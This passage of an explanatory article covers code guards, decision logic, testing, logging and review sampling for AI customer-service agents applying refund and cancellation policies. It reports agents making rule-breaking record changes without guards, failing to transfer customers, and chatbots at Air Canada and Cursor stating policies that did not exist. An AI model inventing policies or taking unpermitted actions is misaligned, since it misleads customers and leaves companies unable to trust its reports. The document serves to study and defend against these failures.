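After these repairs, the guards worked well. Without a guard, Gemma-4-26B, an open model, made 353 changes to records in the airline tasks, and 234 of them (66.3%) broke a rule. With the guard, it made 116 changes, and three of them (2.6%) broke a rule. The number of permitted changes fell only slightly, from 119 to 113. In retail, the share of changes that broke a rule fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. These figures use a strict reading of the rule that customers must confirm changes. On a looser reading, 36.8% of the unguarded airline changes broke a rule.

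When a fact is missing, whether a guard blocks an action depends on how the company writes the rule. For example, a company could write the ban on refunds for disputed payments so that it blocks a refund if there is a dispute, but then refunds will go through when the dispute record is unavailable. The company could instead allow a refund only after a check confirms that there is no dispute. This is safer for the company, but it delays every refund whenever the payments system is down.

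Blocking an action can also leave the customer stuck. In one airline task in *Reason Less, Verify More*, the agent repeatedly ran into the same guard and failed all five attempts. The company should limit repeated blocks, for example by passing the case to a person after the second one. It also needs to make sure the transfer happens. In eight of PolicyGuide's 18 failures on the 40 telecoms tasks, the agent told the customer she needed a transfer but didn't make it. In the other ten, it made a transfer that wasn't needed.

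Rules enforced in code also have to be kept up to date. When the company changed its limit from 14 days to 7, it had to update the prompt, the refund tool and any web page that mentioned the limit. If it forgets the tool, the agent will promise refunds that the guard then blocks. The limit should therefore be stored in one place that both the prompt and the code read from. Yu and colleagues store the original policy sentence with each rule, which makes it easier to find the rules affected by a change.

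### Dividing the cancellation policy

The company can now decide which parts of the cancellation policy to put in code.

| Part of the case | Decided by | How |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the guest wants to cancel or to move her dates | Model | It reads her message and asks if unsure |
| Which limit applies, and whether check-in is far enough away | Code | It reads the dates in the booking record |
| Whether anyone has asked about an emergency | Model and code | The model asks, and code requires a recorded answer |
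| Whether a document shows an emergency | Person | The model passes on any document that might qualify |
| Which action applies | Code | It tests the conditions in order |
| How much to refund | Code | It calculates the amount from the booking |
| Whether the guest agrees to the amount | Guest | She presses a button, and the software then sends the money |
| How to explain the decision | Model | It writes the message around an amount and a reason that code supplies |

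Having the software send the money after the guest confirms is similar to how *CXBENCH* handled forms. The code for choosing the action might look like this:

```
IF the guest booked before 1 June: limit = 14
ELSE: limit = 7

IF the guest booked within the last 24 hours: A1
ELSE IF days until check-in >= limit: A2
ELSE IF there is no answer about an emergency: ask the guest
ELSE IF the guest says there is one but has sent no document: ask for it
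ELSE IF there is a document: A3
ELSE: A4
```

The two "ask" lines, which weren't in the written policy, prevent the agent from treating a missing answer as a no. For this to work, the company should also require a tool call for refusals, so that the agent can't close a case as A4 until the code returns A4. The agent could still tell the guest the wrong thing, but the case would stay open and a reviewer could find it.

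The model doesn't need to judge the letter strictly, because a person will read it anyway. Staff can check a doubtful document in a few minutes, but wrongly rejecting a good one could cost the guest the price of her stay.

This division of work also makes training on synthetic decision trees less useful, because code now finds the matching branch. The model still has to recognise what the guest wants, ask for missing facts and spot a relevant document, but Airbnb's generated examples train it only in the first of these. Tree training is more useful for policies that nobody has put into code, perhaps because there are hundreds of them or they change too often.

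Software companies have begun to sell tools for this approach. Oracle offers one in which a language model turns a policy document into a JavaScript function, which staff then test and publish. In a live conversation, a model extracts the facts and the function returns the decision. The tests are essential because Oracle gives no figures for how often the generated functions are correct, and code that researchers generated for a Dutch government portal matched the original decisions only about half the time.

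Oracle recommends testing values just below, at and above each threshold, and dates on either side of a rule change. For the cancellation policy, the company should test guests who booked on 31 May and on 1 June, each cancelling 6, 7, 8, 13, 14 and 15 days ahead. It should run each of these 12 cases three times, once with a document about an emergency, once with a clear "no" and once with no answer, for 36 tests in all. The policy's owner should write the expected answers, because the model that wrote the code may repeat any misreading of the policy.

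### Evidence from live systems

Observe.AI's orchestrated agents take more than 6,000 calls a day. Balaji and colleagues describe these agents as reliable, but the researchers work for the company and give no error rate for the calls. The call volume shows that the approach works at scale, but not how often the agents take the right action.

Other published figures mostly measure speed or the share of cases that agents resolve. PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) reports that AI tools cut the time the company's advisers spend on each case by 64%. Advisers used to need about ten minutes and 15 screens to issue a discount code, and now they type a prompt. The time saved would be the same if the customer wasn't entitled to a code. The resolution rates from Airbnb and Intercom don't measure whether agents followed policy either. An independent study of live agents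 would need a company's policies and a sample of its conversations, and companies seldom publish either.

Legal disputes and public complaints provide some independent evidence, though only about individual failures. The best-known case is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim in British Columbia. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people traveling because of a death. According to PYMNTS, the chatbot told Moffatt to buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. But the airline didn't accept claims after booking and refused to pay.

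Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". Out-Law News, a legal news service, reports that the airline also argued Moffatt could have found the correct rule through a link in the chatbot's message. The tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. It awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, according to CTV News.

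A similar failure happened in April 2025 at Cursor, which makes a code editor. Some customers were logged out when they switched computers. When one asked why, the company's AI support agent replied that a new policy allowed only one device per subscription. There was no such policy, and some customers cancelled before co-founder Michael Truell publicly corrected the answer.

Both chatbots did harm through what they said, without changing any record, so a guard that checks only tool calls would have had nothing to block. Yu and colleagues explicitly exclude rules about what an agent may say. The two cases don't test an agent trained on decision trees or show how common such mistakes are.

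A company can narrow this gap by having software insert approved wording whenever a customer asks what she is entitled to, much as telephone menus did. The agent can still write the rest of the message, but it should say a refund is on its way only after the refund tool has reported success.

### What to record

To judge a decision later, a reviewer needs to know which rules applied at the time. The company's log for the guest with the letter might look like this:

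```
Date: 3 June
Policy: cancellations, version 8
Limit applied: 14 days (booked before 1 June)
Booked: 2 May (from the booking record)
Check-in: 12 June (from the booking record)
Emergency: guest said yes, hospital letter received
Blocked: refund less a fee, once (check-in under 14 days away)
Matched branch: A3
Result: transferred to staff, who answered after 4 minutes
```

Without the version number, a reviewer who reads the case in August might apply the 7-day limit and mark a correct transfer as a mistake. The log should also record the versions of the prompt, the model and the guard, because a change to any of them could explain a sudden rise in errors. Listing the source of each fact shows whether the agent looked something up or relied on what the guest said.

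The blocked refund is still worth recording, because an agent that often proposes A2 for guests who should get A3 probably misunderstands the limit and may be telling guests the wrong thing. The log will contain private details such as the reason for a hospital stay, so the company should restrict who can read it and delete the documents when it no longer needs them.

### Which cases to review

Staff can't read every conversation, so the company needs a sample. A random sample gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate. If reviewers find no mistakes in 300 randomly chosen cases, the company can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, because

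0.99^300 = 0.05

A random sample contains few examples of a rare mistake. Suppose the company handles 2,000 cancellations a month, 500 of them end in a refusal (A4), and 40 of those refusals are wrong because the guest has a documented emergency. A random sample of 100 cancellations would contain about two of these mistakes, while a random sample of 100 refusals would contain about eight. The company should review both kinds of sample and keep the results separate, since the error rate among refusals will be much higher than the overall rate.

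Reviewers may not be able to tell from the log that a refusal was wrong. If the agent never asked about an emergency, the log won't show whether the guest had a supporting document. Reviewers should count the missing question as an error whatever the outcome, and the company could write to some of the refused guests to ask whether they had one.

The company should also review a sample of the actions its guards block. Live service has no answer key, so a person has to judge whether each sampled block was right. If an airline had reviewed ten of the baggage guard's blocks, it would almost certainly have noticed that most of them were wrong.

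### Handing over to a person

The policy requires the agent to transfer the guest with the letter to a person. Other guests may need a person because a clause is ambiguous, a guard keeps blocking the agent, a record is unavailable or they ask for one. The agent should pass on the facts it has confirmed, any documents and the reason for the transfer, so that the guest doesn't have to explain about her father again.

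Large companies that break California's new handover law can be fined up to $5,000 per violation, PYMNTS reports. Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building handovers into their customer-service software. Zendesk has also stopped charging for conversations that a person finishes, so its clients no longer pay for both the AI agent and the employee.

Each new guard or cautious rule sends more cases to staff. If the company sends every doubtful document to a person without adding staff, guests may wait for hours, and some will give up. A guest who gives up gets no refund, just as if the agent had chosen A4, but the log will show a correct transfer. The company should therefore record how long each guest waits and how many leave before anyone answers.
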